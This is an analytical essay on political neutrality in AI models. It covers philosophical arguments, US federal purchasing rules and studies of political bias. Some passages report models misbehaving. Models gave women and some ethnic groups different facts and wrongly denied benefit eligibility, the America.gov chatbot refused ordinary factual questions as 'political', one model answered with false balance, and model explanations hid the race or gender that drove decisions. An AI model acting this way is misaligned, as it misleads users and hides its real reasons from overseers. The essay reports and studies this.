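Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a state cannot be neutral. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains and defends his argument. For Raz, a neutral party helps or hinders both sides of a conflict equally. He considers Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no dealings with either country. Suppose Uruguay could supply something useful that only one of them lacked. Sending it would help that country, but withholding it might count as a hindrance. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline from which one measures help and harm, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another.

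The council's ranking has the same problem. Someone who treats existing tax law as the baseline may ignore the builder's tax relief, while someone whose baseline is a world without subsidies will count it.

Raz also denied that neutrality is always fair. In an example he takes from Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to intervene in a quarrel. The stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. He is neutral in both cases, but the weaker child has good reason to complain.

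In Iwasa's numerical example, two people want −4 and 6 units of a public good. The state can provide 1, which is five units from what each wants. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would be 1,004 and 994 units from what the first two want and 999 from what the third wants. These distances differ by only about 1%, but nobody wants anything close to 1,000. A developer could make the same mistake with a model whose answers annoy everyone equally, so a useful standard has to reward both how much people like the answers and how equally they like them.

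Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz's alternative to neutrality was perfectionism, the view that the state should promote good lives. Patten replies that perfectionist policies are unfair to people who don't change their ways, because they bear the burdens and get none of the benefits.

### The case that no model can be neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues extend these doubts to language models. They give several reasons:

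- Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
- Nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or predict all the effects of a decision.
- People choose and label a model's training data, and they bring their own biases.
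- A model's outputs vary, so it can be neutral on average and still favour a side in a particular answer.

These reasons count against different kinds of neutrality. The lack of a midpoint rules out defining a neutral model as a centrist one, but a model can treat two applicants alike without locating the political centre. The point about inaction applies mainly to neutrality of effect. The difficulty of knowing intentions matters less if neutrality means equal treatment, because a swap test does not depend on anyone's intentions. Patten would accept that neutrality rests on particular values. On his account, fairness is the reason for a state to be neutral, which is no more contradictory than a neutral referee caring about the rules.

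Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Many people prefer models that share their views, and some regard enforced balance as censorship. Companies have free-speech rights. A model that presents every view can overwhelm its users, and it may have to draw on worse information for some views than for others. But neutrality respects people's right to make up their own minds, and nobody can be sure which political views are best. Most of the objections are about conversation. An applicant for housing money has no comparable interest in a model that shares their politics, because all they could gain from it is an unfair advantage.

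Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, people can still compare how neutral models are. Suppose changing an applicant's party moves one model's scores by 0.2 standard deviations and another's by 0.02. The second model is closer to neutral treatment. Fisher and colleagues support such comparisons with Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reports that Raz thought a state could not even approximate neutrality. The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only after someone has chosen a baseline. The party-swap test provides a baseline because both versions of the application have the same merits. However, the comparison holds only for that test, and the model with the smaller gap might have more lopsided effects.

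### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to the range of models on offer.

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, sometimes even with harmless questions |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts instead of an answer | The choice of facts can still suggest a view |
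| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | The answer can still sway the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently, whoever the user is | It cannot tailor answers to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what users already believe |
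| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Range of models | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

A model that avoids taking a stance can easily convey one anyway. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the model could reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18, which is neutral but doesn't help the user. If it replies that schools currently get 30%, the user may conclude that 30% is the right amount.

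Fisher and colleagues suggest providing system transparency through a "political nutrition label", which would list a model's leanings on separate dimensions, such as economic and social questions, and the likely sources of those leanings. Different countries would need different labels.

A developer cannot use all eight techniques together, because a model cannot respond consistently to all users and also mirror each one's politics. In a test of older models, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while the Chinese model R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checks of a small sample reached only 75% agreement. Americans in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, so presenting several views may not be enough to make readers see a model as balanced.

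### Equal approval from both sides

A developer could ask the people who disagree, rather than experts, what is balanced. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a model should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their view, and the two sides should approve at the same rate. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute in terms that all the main participants accept as fair.

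Stray does not require a model's answer to leave people's opinions unchanged. A model trained never to shift anyone's vote would have to hide good arguments and might even lie.

Suppose residents are arguing about a new housing estate and a developer surveys them about three possible answers:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
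| B | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

C has the smallest gap, but both sides like B better. The definition therefore starts by removing every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, here A and B. From these, the developer picks the one with the smallest gap:

y\* = the answer on the frontier with the lowest |s₁ − s₂|

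Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval rates, and the rule selects B. It gives each side equal weight, whatever its size. If 70% of residents support the estate, A has 68% approval overall and B has 59%, so a simple majority vote would choose A.

The rule can also require giving up a lot of approval on one side for a tiny gain on the other. If a fourth answer had the approval of 90% of supporters and 57% of opponents, the developer would still have to choose B, lowering approval among supporters by 30 points to raise it among opponents by one. A developer might reasonably prefer a version of the rule that tolerates small gaps.

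Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the definition on 7,434 Americans in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They used 200 questions on 20 contested issues, such as gun control and school vouchers, and took nearly all of the questions from Reddit posts. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings averaged about 0.75 for answers that argued for the participant's own side and less than 0.5 for answers that argued for the other side. Balanced answers, which gave each side one short paragraph, averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. This type of answer best met the definition on 60% of the issues.

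The models' ordinary answers did worse than the balanced answer. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.60 on the conservative side and 0.72 on the liberal side. Grok's averages were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both were well below those of the balanced answer, much like answer C. People accepted balance less readily on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, apparently because they objected to hearing the other side at all.

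### When one side is misinformed

Approval is a poor guide if many people on one side have their facts wrong. Suppose opponents of the housing estate believe that the city has 10,000 empty homes, while a careful count found 1,000. Answer A gives the correct number, and answer B is that estimates vary widely. If approval is the same as before, the developer has to create false balance by choosing B, which is vaguer and less accurate.

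Stray expects well-informed people to protect the standard by marking down misleading answers. Supporters do so in this example, where their approval drops from 80% for A to 60% for B, but B still has the smaller gap. Their approval of B would have to fall below 18% for that to change.

A better answer might avoid the problem by giving the correct number, explaining where the higher one came from, and then setting out the opponents' other concerns, such as traffic. If 70% of supporters and 62% of opponents approved of it, it would have higher approval than B on both sides. Stray and colleagues hope that their standard will favour accurate answers in this way, but they tested only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

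The developer also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray thinks a model shouldn't routinely hedge about the shape of the earth, but should include the best flat-earth arguments if the user believes them, and perhaps if an important policy depends on the question, so that people can see that they fail. For less extreme cases, Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on group size. If an answer has room for four positions, it should represent the view of any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. This rule gives the developer less discretion, but a false belief would qualify if enough people held it.

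### Whether neutrality protects the status quo

Critics on the left often object that treating unequal parties equally preserves the inequality between them. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applies this objection to language models. Rystrøm tested Delphi, a research model that learned moral judgements from crowd workers, and found that its answers were closer to Democrats' views than to those of the average user of a voting-advice site. Rystrøm is more concerned that a developer who markets such a model as neutral presents the dominant view as simply normal, which can further exclude minorities.

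The objection applies to decisions too. If the council gives extra points to bidders that have already built 500 homes, it judges every bidder by the same rule, but new housing associations will keep losing to established builders.

Stray and colleagues offer three replies. Equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and the less powerful side is often the smaller one. Favouring one side would also drive the other to its own sources of information. And people disagree about which side has more power.

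The first reply fails when the weaker side is the majority, as when many tenants face a few landlords. The second is weak when a model helps make decisions, because applicants cannot switch to another model if they distrust the one that scores them. The third reply is stronger, because anyone who adjusts a model to compensate for unequal power has to decide who is weaker and by how much, and those are political judgements. The council could still account for disadvantage by adding a criterion in favour of new builders, publishing it and defending it. If the model's developer made a hidden adjustment instead, bidders could not challenge it.

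### From conversation to decisions

A model that answers a question about housing can describe both sides' arguments without choosing between them, but a model that ranks two housing proposals for a council has to put one first. Refusing to rank them would suit people who want nothing built, and presenting both views would leave the choice to the councillors. If the model mirrored its user's politics, the ranking would depend on which official typed the request. Offering a choice of models doesn't help the bidders, because the council chooses which one to use.

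Uniform neutrality carries over best, since the council can check it with a swap test. Transparency also helps, because bidders who know about a model's leaning can ask the council to run that test.

Equal approval works badly if the council asks people about the outcome. Suppose 80% of the left and 30% of the right would approve of a win for the housing association, and the figures for the builder are the reverse. Both outcomes have a gap of 50 points, so the rule gives no way to choose between them. The council could divide its money and fund 50 homes of each kind, but a job or a court ruling can't be split.

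It might instead ask residents to approve the scoring rules before anyone submits a proposal. This resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. The resemblance is only partial, because many residents could guess which rules would help their side. Stray and colleagues studied only written answers, so it is unclear whether political opponents would agree on scoring rules as readily as they agreed on balanced paragraphs.

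Without such an agreement, equal treatment doesn't settle the most important choice, which is what costs to count. If the council counts only grants, the builder costs £100,000 a home and the association £120,000, so the builder wins. If it also counts tax relief, the builder costs £160,000 and the association £150,000, so the association wins. A model can apply either rule to both bidders without favouring anyone, and pass a swap test. The council has to choose the rule, and it should do so before it knows who will benefit.

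## When accuracy and balance conflict: the US federal purchasing rules

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to require in their contracts that the language models they buy be both truthful and politically neutral. A model can't always be both, because a true answer sometimes helps one political side.

### The two principles

President Trump set these requirements in Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order applies only to models that federal agencies buy. It describes the government as hesitant to regulate AI in the private market, although the FTC has since proposed policing the accuracy of commercial models under consumer law.

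The first principle is "truth-seeking". When a user asks for facts or analysis, the model must answer truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and express uncertainty when the evidence is limited or conflicting.

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", has two parts. The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not distort its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer must also not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Developers can meet this transparency condition by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results, but the first part still requires the model to be neutral.

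In the order's main example, an image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers because its developer had trained it to put diversity before accuracy. That model violated both principles, and fixing it would have satisfied both. The order seems to have been written with such cases in mind, since it does not rank the principles for cases in which they conflict.

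Critics can object that the order takes a political side. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" are among the concepts it says DEI brings into models. Researchers study whether and to what extent both exist, so a model that accurately reported their findings might look ideological. When he signed the order, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Defenders can reply that the binding rule covers all partisan judgements, and that the budget office left out the reference to DEI when it restated the principle for agencies.

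### From principles to contract terms

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. OMB published its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to supply information.

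For every language model it buys, an agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a document describing the model, often with its training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can also ask for enhanced disclosure, depending on how it plans to use the model. This may include the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. The agency can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules, which would include Colorado's law and the EU's AI Act.

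The contract should make these terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for taking the model out of service. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and include a procedure for staff to report bad outputs. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

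The memo sets the same minimum for any language model an agency buys, whether it drafts newsletters or ranks disability claims. Agencies may demand more for riskier uses, but the only ones OMB singles out are those where the public uses the model directly. An internal tool that screens applications may affect people far more, but OMB leaves any extra scrutiny of it to the agency. Someone who wants limits only where the stakes are high would object that the rules cover newsletters at all and that they require too little for disability claims. OMB could answer that an agency often buys one general-purpose model for many tasks and can't foresee them all when it signs the contract.

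The rules don't apply to national security systems or to contractors who use AI incidentally for their own paperwork. An agency that downloads a free open-source model has no vendor to sign the terms, so OMB asks the agency only to check the model against the principles before using it.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. The evidence on paired prompts supports the first complaint, because a vendor that chooses its own grader can raise its score without changing its model. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.

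The order also doesn't create a right that members of the public can enforce in court. If someone lost a grant because of a slanted model, they would have to sue under another law or the Constitution, as the scholars who lost their humanities grants did.

### How agencies have applied the rules

The Department of Energy's instructions to its purchasing staff, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), date from 8 May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. Unlike the memo, they require the office that wants an AI system to classify its impact as low, moderate or high before the purchase. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing, credit and jobs. Buying a high-impact system requires the written agreement of the department's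 chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval.

The department also wrote a contract clause that defines neutrality differently from Trump's order. The order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements, while the clause requires that the system not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behaviour. In Patten's terms, this moves from neutral aims towards neutral treatment, so the clause can also apply to bias that no developer intended. It requires contractors to test for demographic as well as ideological bias.

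Contractors must use paired prompts where feasible, correct at their own expense any significant bias the government finds, and recheck the system every year. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. They must also accept that the AI's output is only advisory, although the budget experiment with hidden chatbot instructions showed how easily a biased chatbot can sway the person making the decision.

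The clause applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. It covers only purchases where AI is a main part, and it excludes contracts for outside organisations to manage and operate the department's facilities, including most of its national laboratories. The department considers the rules too complicated to apply to research for now and promises further guidance.

Standard terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, would reach much further. GSA's draft AI clause, published on 6 March 2026, would have let officials check contractors' systems for bias and ideological neutrality without warning, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal on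 26 May (Bean, Kinney & Korman, *AI Guardrails Meet Federal Contracting*, 2026). GSA also revised the draft, softening a ban on foreign AI but keeping the requirement to follow Trump's two principles (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* compares the versions).

### When a true answer favours one side

The conflict between the principles is easier to see in the Energy Department's clause, which requires that a model's default answers not disadvantage any "viewpoint". If a user asks why the climate is warming, the correct answer is that greenhouse gas emissions are the main cause, and that answer disadvantages the view that they are not. The clause also requires accuracy, but doesn't specify which duty comes first.

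An answer meant to satisfy everyone may create **false balance** by presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an older test of election answers, found that Claude described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue". The description sounded fair to both sides but left out that several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's victory there.

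False balance can also change a decision. Suppose an agency lends to farmers and refuses any loan with more than a 25% chance of default. One farm's risk of default is 30% based on the best evidence on drought, but people who reject that evidence estimate it at 10%. A model that averages the two estimates reports 20%, and the agency approves a loan it should have refused under its own rule.

Truth-seeking often requires balance. Economists disagree about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so a model that reported only one side's estimate would misrepresent the evidence. Truth-seeking and neutrality rarely conflict on questions that don't divide the parties. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality. The two principles conflict when the parties disagree about a fact and the evidence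 favours one of them.

Tests of even-handedness can't detect false balance. A model that wrote equally persuasive articles for and against the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election would get full marks on a paired-prompt test. To check accuracy, a tester needs questions with known answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research group ISD, reports a September 2026 test of models from six developers. For each of ten US states, ISD asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and five hostile ones about past controversies or disputed claims, in both English and Spanish, for a total of 400 answers per model.

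An agency could test for both accuracy and balance and keep the scores separate, so that well-matched essays couldn't offset evasive answers about facts. OMB's list of enhanced disclosures includes bias tests and accuracy benchmarks, but an agency doesn't have to request either.

### Whether training for truth makes a model lean left

If accuracy itself pushed models to the left, no developer could fully satisfy both principles. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of such a push in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the language model learns to give high-scoring ones. They trained several reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using statements mostly about everyday and scientific facts.

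The researchers then gave the reward models nearly 14,000 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. It was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

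Part of the lean on some topics may exist because the left is more often right about the facts. This fits the result on climate, where one party's politicians dispute well-established science more often. But it can't explain all of the lean, because many of the statements were about what the government should do, and no dataset of scientific facts can show that the government should support unions.

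*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* offers a broader explanation, arguing that honesty and avoiding harm, which developers train models to value, are closer to left-wing principles. Conservatives would dispute that, since they also value honesty and often disagree with the left about what causes harm. The argument also doesn't explain why the lean was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

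The lean may instead come from earlier training. Fulay and colleagues built their reward models on Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues later found that Pythia's pre-training text leans left. A model trained on many progressive claims written in the style of a reference work might score them as more truthful, whatever their content. Fulay and colleagues looked for political content and telltale wording in the truthfulness data and found too little to explain the lean, which makes pre-training a more likely source. The lean could also come from the test statements, because GPT-3.5 generated them and might have made one side's sound more reasonable.

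Later results are mixed. Debevc and colleagues and Exler and colleagues both found that larger models leaned further left on questionnaires, matching the pattern in Fulay and colleagues' 2024 reward models. Yet the latest Claude models score above 98% for even-handedness, so a developer can train a model to argue for both sides equally well. Neither result isolates the effect of training for truth. The 2024 reward models were also small, and commercial developers now train on a much wider range of goals.

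An agency therefore has to look at the individual topics, because a left lean on such a test doesn't prove that the developer encoded an ideology or show that the left is correct. The agency can compare the model's preferences with the evidence when the statements are factual, but accuracy isn't a justification for a consistent preference when they are about values.

### Facts that change with the user

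A model can also violate both principles at once by giving different people different facts. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, on 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people of known age, gender and ethnicity. They added a question to the end of each conversation as if the same person had asked it, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. They then measured the probability the model gave to "yes" and to "no", and labelled each answer liberal or conservative.

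Both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and to Hispanic users than to White ones. They gave more conservative answers to older users and to Black users. The questions were factual, so the right answer was the same for everyone. The models tended to shift in the same direction for the same groups, with a correlation of 0.81.

The same pattern appeared in answers about government benefits. Given all the relevant details, both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible, although gender did not affect eligibility. A woman who trusted a wrong answer might never apply, so there would be no decision for an official to review.

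The average shifts were small. Those for gender and ethnicity would move a 50% chance of a liberal answer to roughly 52% or 53%. In two of the three kinds of conversation, people were discussing their values or something controversial, so the models may have been responding to opinions the users had already expressed. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the kind of conversation but not for those opinions. Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, so the result for them may say little about Black Americans. The researchers measured consistency, not correctness, so they can't tell which groups got worse information.

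An ordinary bias test would miss this problem because it asks the model each question without any earlier conversation. The order's ban on intentional bias probably wouldn't cover it either, since nothing suggests that the developers intended these shifts. The truth-seeking principle is more useful here, because if a model answers a factual question differently for two people, at least one of them is getting a less accurate answer. An agency could check for this by giving the model past conversations with the public, with personal details removed, and then asking it a fixed set of questions.

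### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that runs on Grok and Google's Gemini and uses official government sources to answer questions. Journalists soon noticed that it contradicted him. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot found no sign in official sources that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result. The chatbot also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and cited the constitutional ban on electing anyone president more than twice.

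While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began refusing such questions, calling them "political". For *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked it whether grocery prices had fallen sharply. It correctly answered no in the morning, refused in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. The next day, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it refused some users and answered others. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it would not discuss fraud in 2020 but still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden.

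| Time | Question | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | No sharp fall since January 2025 | Legum |
| 29 September, during the launch | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and convictions | Refused | Weissert |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020 | Refused for Lotz, while a colleague in Arkansas was told Biden | Lotz |
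| 30 September | Fraud in 2020 | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | "Worst inflation ever" under Biden | Not supported by official data | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Who won in 2020 | Biden | Lotz |

These reports show that the answers changed, then changed back for at least some people, but not why. Legum calls the refusals censorship, and the headline on Weissert's article blames the White House. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

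The timing suggests a deliberate change. The refusals began within hours of the first embarrassing answers and used similar phrases about politics. But experts gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A model may treat an election question as borderline political, so that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also differ in what they treat as political. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so two people could get different responses at the same moment. Someone may also have added an instruction to avoid politics, which the models applied unevenly. The public can't see the instructions or a record of when they changed, which would probably settle the matter.

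Under the truth-seeking principle, the original answers look right, even though they helped the president's opponents. The refusals are harder to judge. Refusing to name the winner of an election involves no false claim and treats Democratic and Republican users alike, but it withholds a settled fact in the government's own records. Refusing to discuss grocery prices is even harder to defend as neutral, since anyone can look up the official statistics.

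The purchasing rules would help little if officials had caused the refusals. The contract terms bind vendors, and the disclosures go to the agency, which would already know what it had done. A vendor could comply fully while the government added its own instructions. The same gap appeared when officials used ChatGPT to sort humanities grants, because a limit on the developer doesn't control the deployer. A requirement to publish the instructions given to any chatbot that speaks for the government would close part of this gap.

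So far America.gov only answers questions, but according to Lotz, a version planned for early 2027 will let people complete forms and applications, such as those for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. If a filter for political questions also caught a question about abortion coverage or refugee status, an applicant could miss out on help for reasons nobody had disclosed.

### The case for accuracy as the only limit

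Some people see the America.gov case as a reason to drop the neutrality principle and keep the accuracy principle. Accuracy has a standard outside politics, because courts, statistical agencies and scientists can show that a claim is wrong whichever party makes it. But the neutral position shifts whenever a party changes its views. If one party began to deny that a vaccine works, a model that stayed balanced between the parties would have to become less accurate, and a health official who relied on it would make worse decisions.

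Requiring accuracy also achieves much of what people want from neutrality. If a funder gives two otherwise identical applications different scores because one applicant volunteered for the Republicans, at least one score is wrong, and a swap test can reveal the error. A model that describes one side's evidence carefully and leaves out the other's is also inaccurate, because its summary is misleading as a whole even if each sentence is true.

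Finally, a rule about accuracy gives officials less room to punish a model for its politics. An administration that dislikes a correct answer about climate change can call it ideological, but would find it much harder to prove it false. This protection depends on who judges accuracy, because an agency that both buys the model and decides what is true could declare an unwelcome answer inaccurate.

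### What the facts leave open

The strongest reply is that many decisions depend on values, and a perfectly accurate model can still take a political stance on those. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to detect fraud, and its estimates are exactly right. Among 100 claims that it rates 60% likely to be fraudulent, 60 are. If the agency stops all 100 payments, it prevents 60 frauds and cuts off 40 honest families. The agency should stop payment when

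p > w/(1 + w)

Here p is the probability of fraud, and w is how many times worse it is to cut off an honest family than to pay a fraudulent claim. If the two mistakes are equally bad, w is 1 and the agency should stop paying claims when p is above 50%, including these. If cutting off an honest family is three times as bad, the threshold is 75% and the agency should pay these claims. The agency can't determine w from facts about the claims, and voters on the left and right would often choose different values.

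Supporters of accuracy can argue that officials should choose w and the model should only estimate p. That works well when officials write the rule down, but not when they ask the model to "recommend an appropriate action", because the model then has to choose a threshold itself, perhaps without anyone noticing. CRANE's criterion on the importance of a threat leaves a similar gap.

Accuracy also sets no limit on the question a deployer asks, as the cancelled humanities grants showed.

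An agency can reduce the conflict by applying the two principles to different parts of a decision. In the farm loan example, the model should estimate the risk of drought from the best evidence, even if one party dislikes the result. Changing the farmer's party should not change the estimate. Officials should decide how much risk taxpayers bear, and they can publish the 25% limit and defend it.

This division doesn't work when people disagree about whether a question is factual. Many researchers consider systemic racism measurable, for instance by sending employers identical applications under different names, while Trump's order describes it as part of an ideology. A model that helps a civil rights office decide which complaints to investigate has to handle the concept somehow, and neither principle determines which view it should take.

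## Who may set the limits: the argument from democratic legitimacy

The officials who decide how much risk taxpayers bear on farm loans have to defend that choice, and voters can replace the government they serve. Nobody voted for the political stance of a language model. For many supporters of limits, that is reason enough to keep the stance out of public decisions, even if it happens to be right. Their argument has three steps:

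1. Decisions that bind people need reasons, and those people must be able to hold someone to account for them.
2. A model's political stance comes from its developer, and no electorate chose the developer's politics.
3. That stance should therefore not settle anyone's case.

### Reasons that others could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, makes the first step precise by defining accountability. A decision-maker is accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. For example, when a bank's automated system refuses a loan, the customer can ask why. If the answer isn't good enough, the bank might have to pay a penalty or have a person reconsider the application.

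But the bank and the customer may disagree about what a good answer is. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, while under the customer's standards even a very careful system will fail whenever someone objects. Binns proposes public reason, a test from political philosophy that Rawls helped develop. Under this test, decision-makers must appeal to principles that all reasonable people could accept, such as equality of opportunity, and not to a contested religious, moral or political doctrine.

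Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. By the same reasoning, a model's view of regulation could be correct and still be the wrong basis for refusing someone a grant, so making models more accurate would not resolve this objection.

The first step applies most clearly to governments. Binns thinks elected governments may rightly face stricter standards than private companies, although companies often have to justify themselves too. Few people object when dating sites sort people by sex or when a political party hires a speechwriter who agrees with it. A welfare office doesn't have that freedom, and private employers and banks fall somewhere in between.

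Public reason works less well when both sides appeal to the same principle. Some people think a funder must ask about diversity to give everyone an equal opportunity, while others think that asking denies it. Binns acknowledges that shared principles are hard to separate from controversial ones. Public reason clearly rules out rejecting someone for supporting the wrong party, but it does not settle how important research on software liability is.

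Elected legislators already regulate lending, hiring and public benefits, which might make the test seem redundant. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to justify a system forces its deployer to state its goals in advance. Binns suggests that the justification may fail by default if a deployer can say only that a neural network produced the answer. Language models make a missing justification harder to notice because they readily generate reasons. Karvonen and Marks found that the reasons models gave never mentioned the race or gender that had changed the decision.

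### Unelected officials and unelected developers

The second step is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because no electorate chose the politics of civil servants or grant reviewers either. Their decisions are legitimate because the law creates their posts, their superiors can overrule or dismiss them, and courts can review what they do. A model can be used within the same system of accountability. In the humanities grants case, the judge treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, so officials had to answer for them.

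The argument also depends on the premise that deployers cannot answer for a stance they did not choose and cannot see. This is often true today. An agency that buys a general-purpose model rarely knows how it will interpret a word like "importance". An official who tells an applicant that the model gave a low score has not given a reason. The problem is much the same if the stance came from the training text and the developer never intended it, because then nobody chose it.

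The premise is weaker if the agency writes detailed criteria, tests the model on its own cases and can show applicants what would have changed their scores. The legitimacy argument is therefore at least as strong a reason to require deployers to know and justify what their models do as it is to limit developers.

### One model in many offices

Supporters of limits also argue from scale. An applicant who meets a hostile official may do better at another office. Suppose a well-qualified person applies to ten offices, where each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of such applicants. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten reject this person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the ten offices share one model that repeats the same mistake, the probability is 20%.

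In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) trace the best-known version of this argument to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. One arbitrary rejection may do little harm, but losing access to a whole field of work is serious enough to need a justification. Creel's preferred remedy is for employers to add some randomness to their screening, so that the same people are not rejected every time.

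Creel also co-wrote the largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which examined 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applicants using online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, people had to send 25 applications to bring this risk below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

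These were not language models, and some of the 4% may have been poor candidates whom any good system would reject. Every applicant would also have passed at least one of the vendor's models. An earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American companies found no such pattern, since chance alone accurately predicted how often someone failed everywhere. The researchers sent the applications themselves, so the applicants may have differed less in quality than real ones do.

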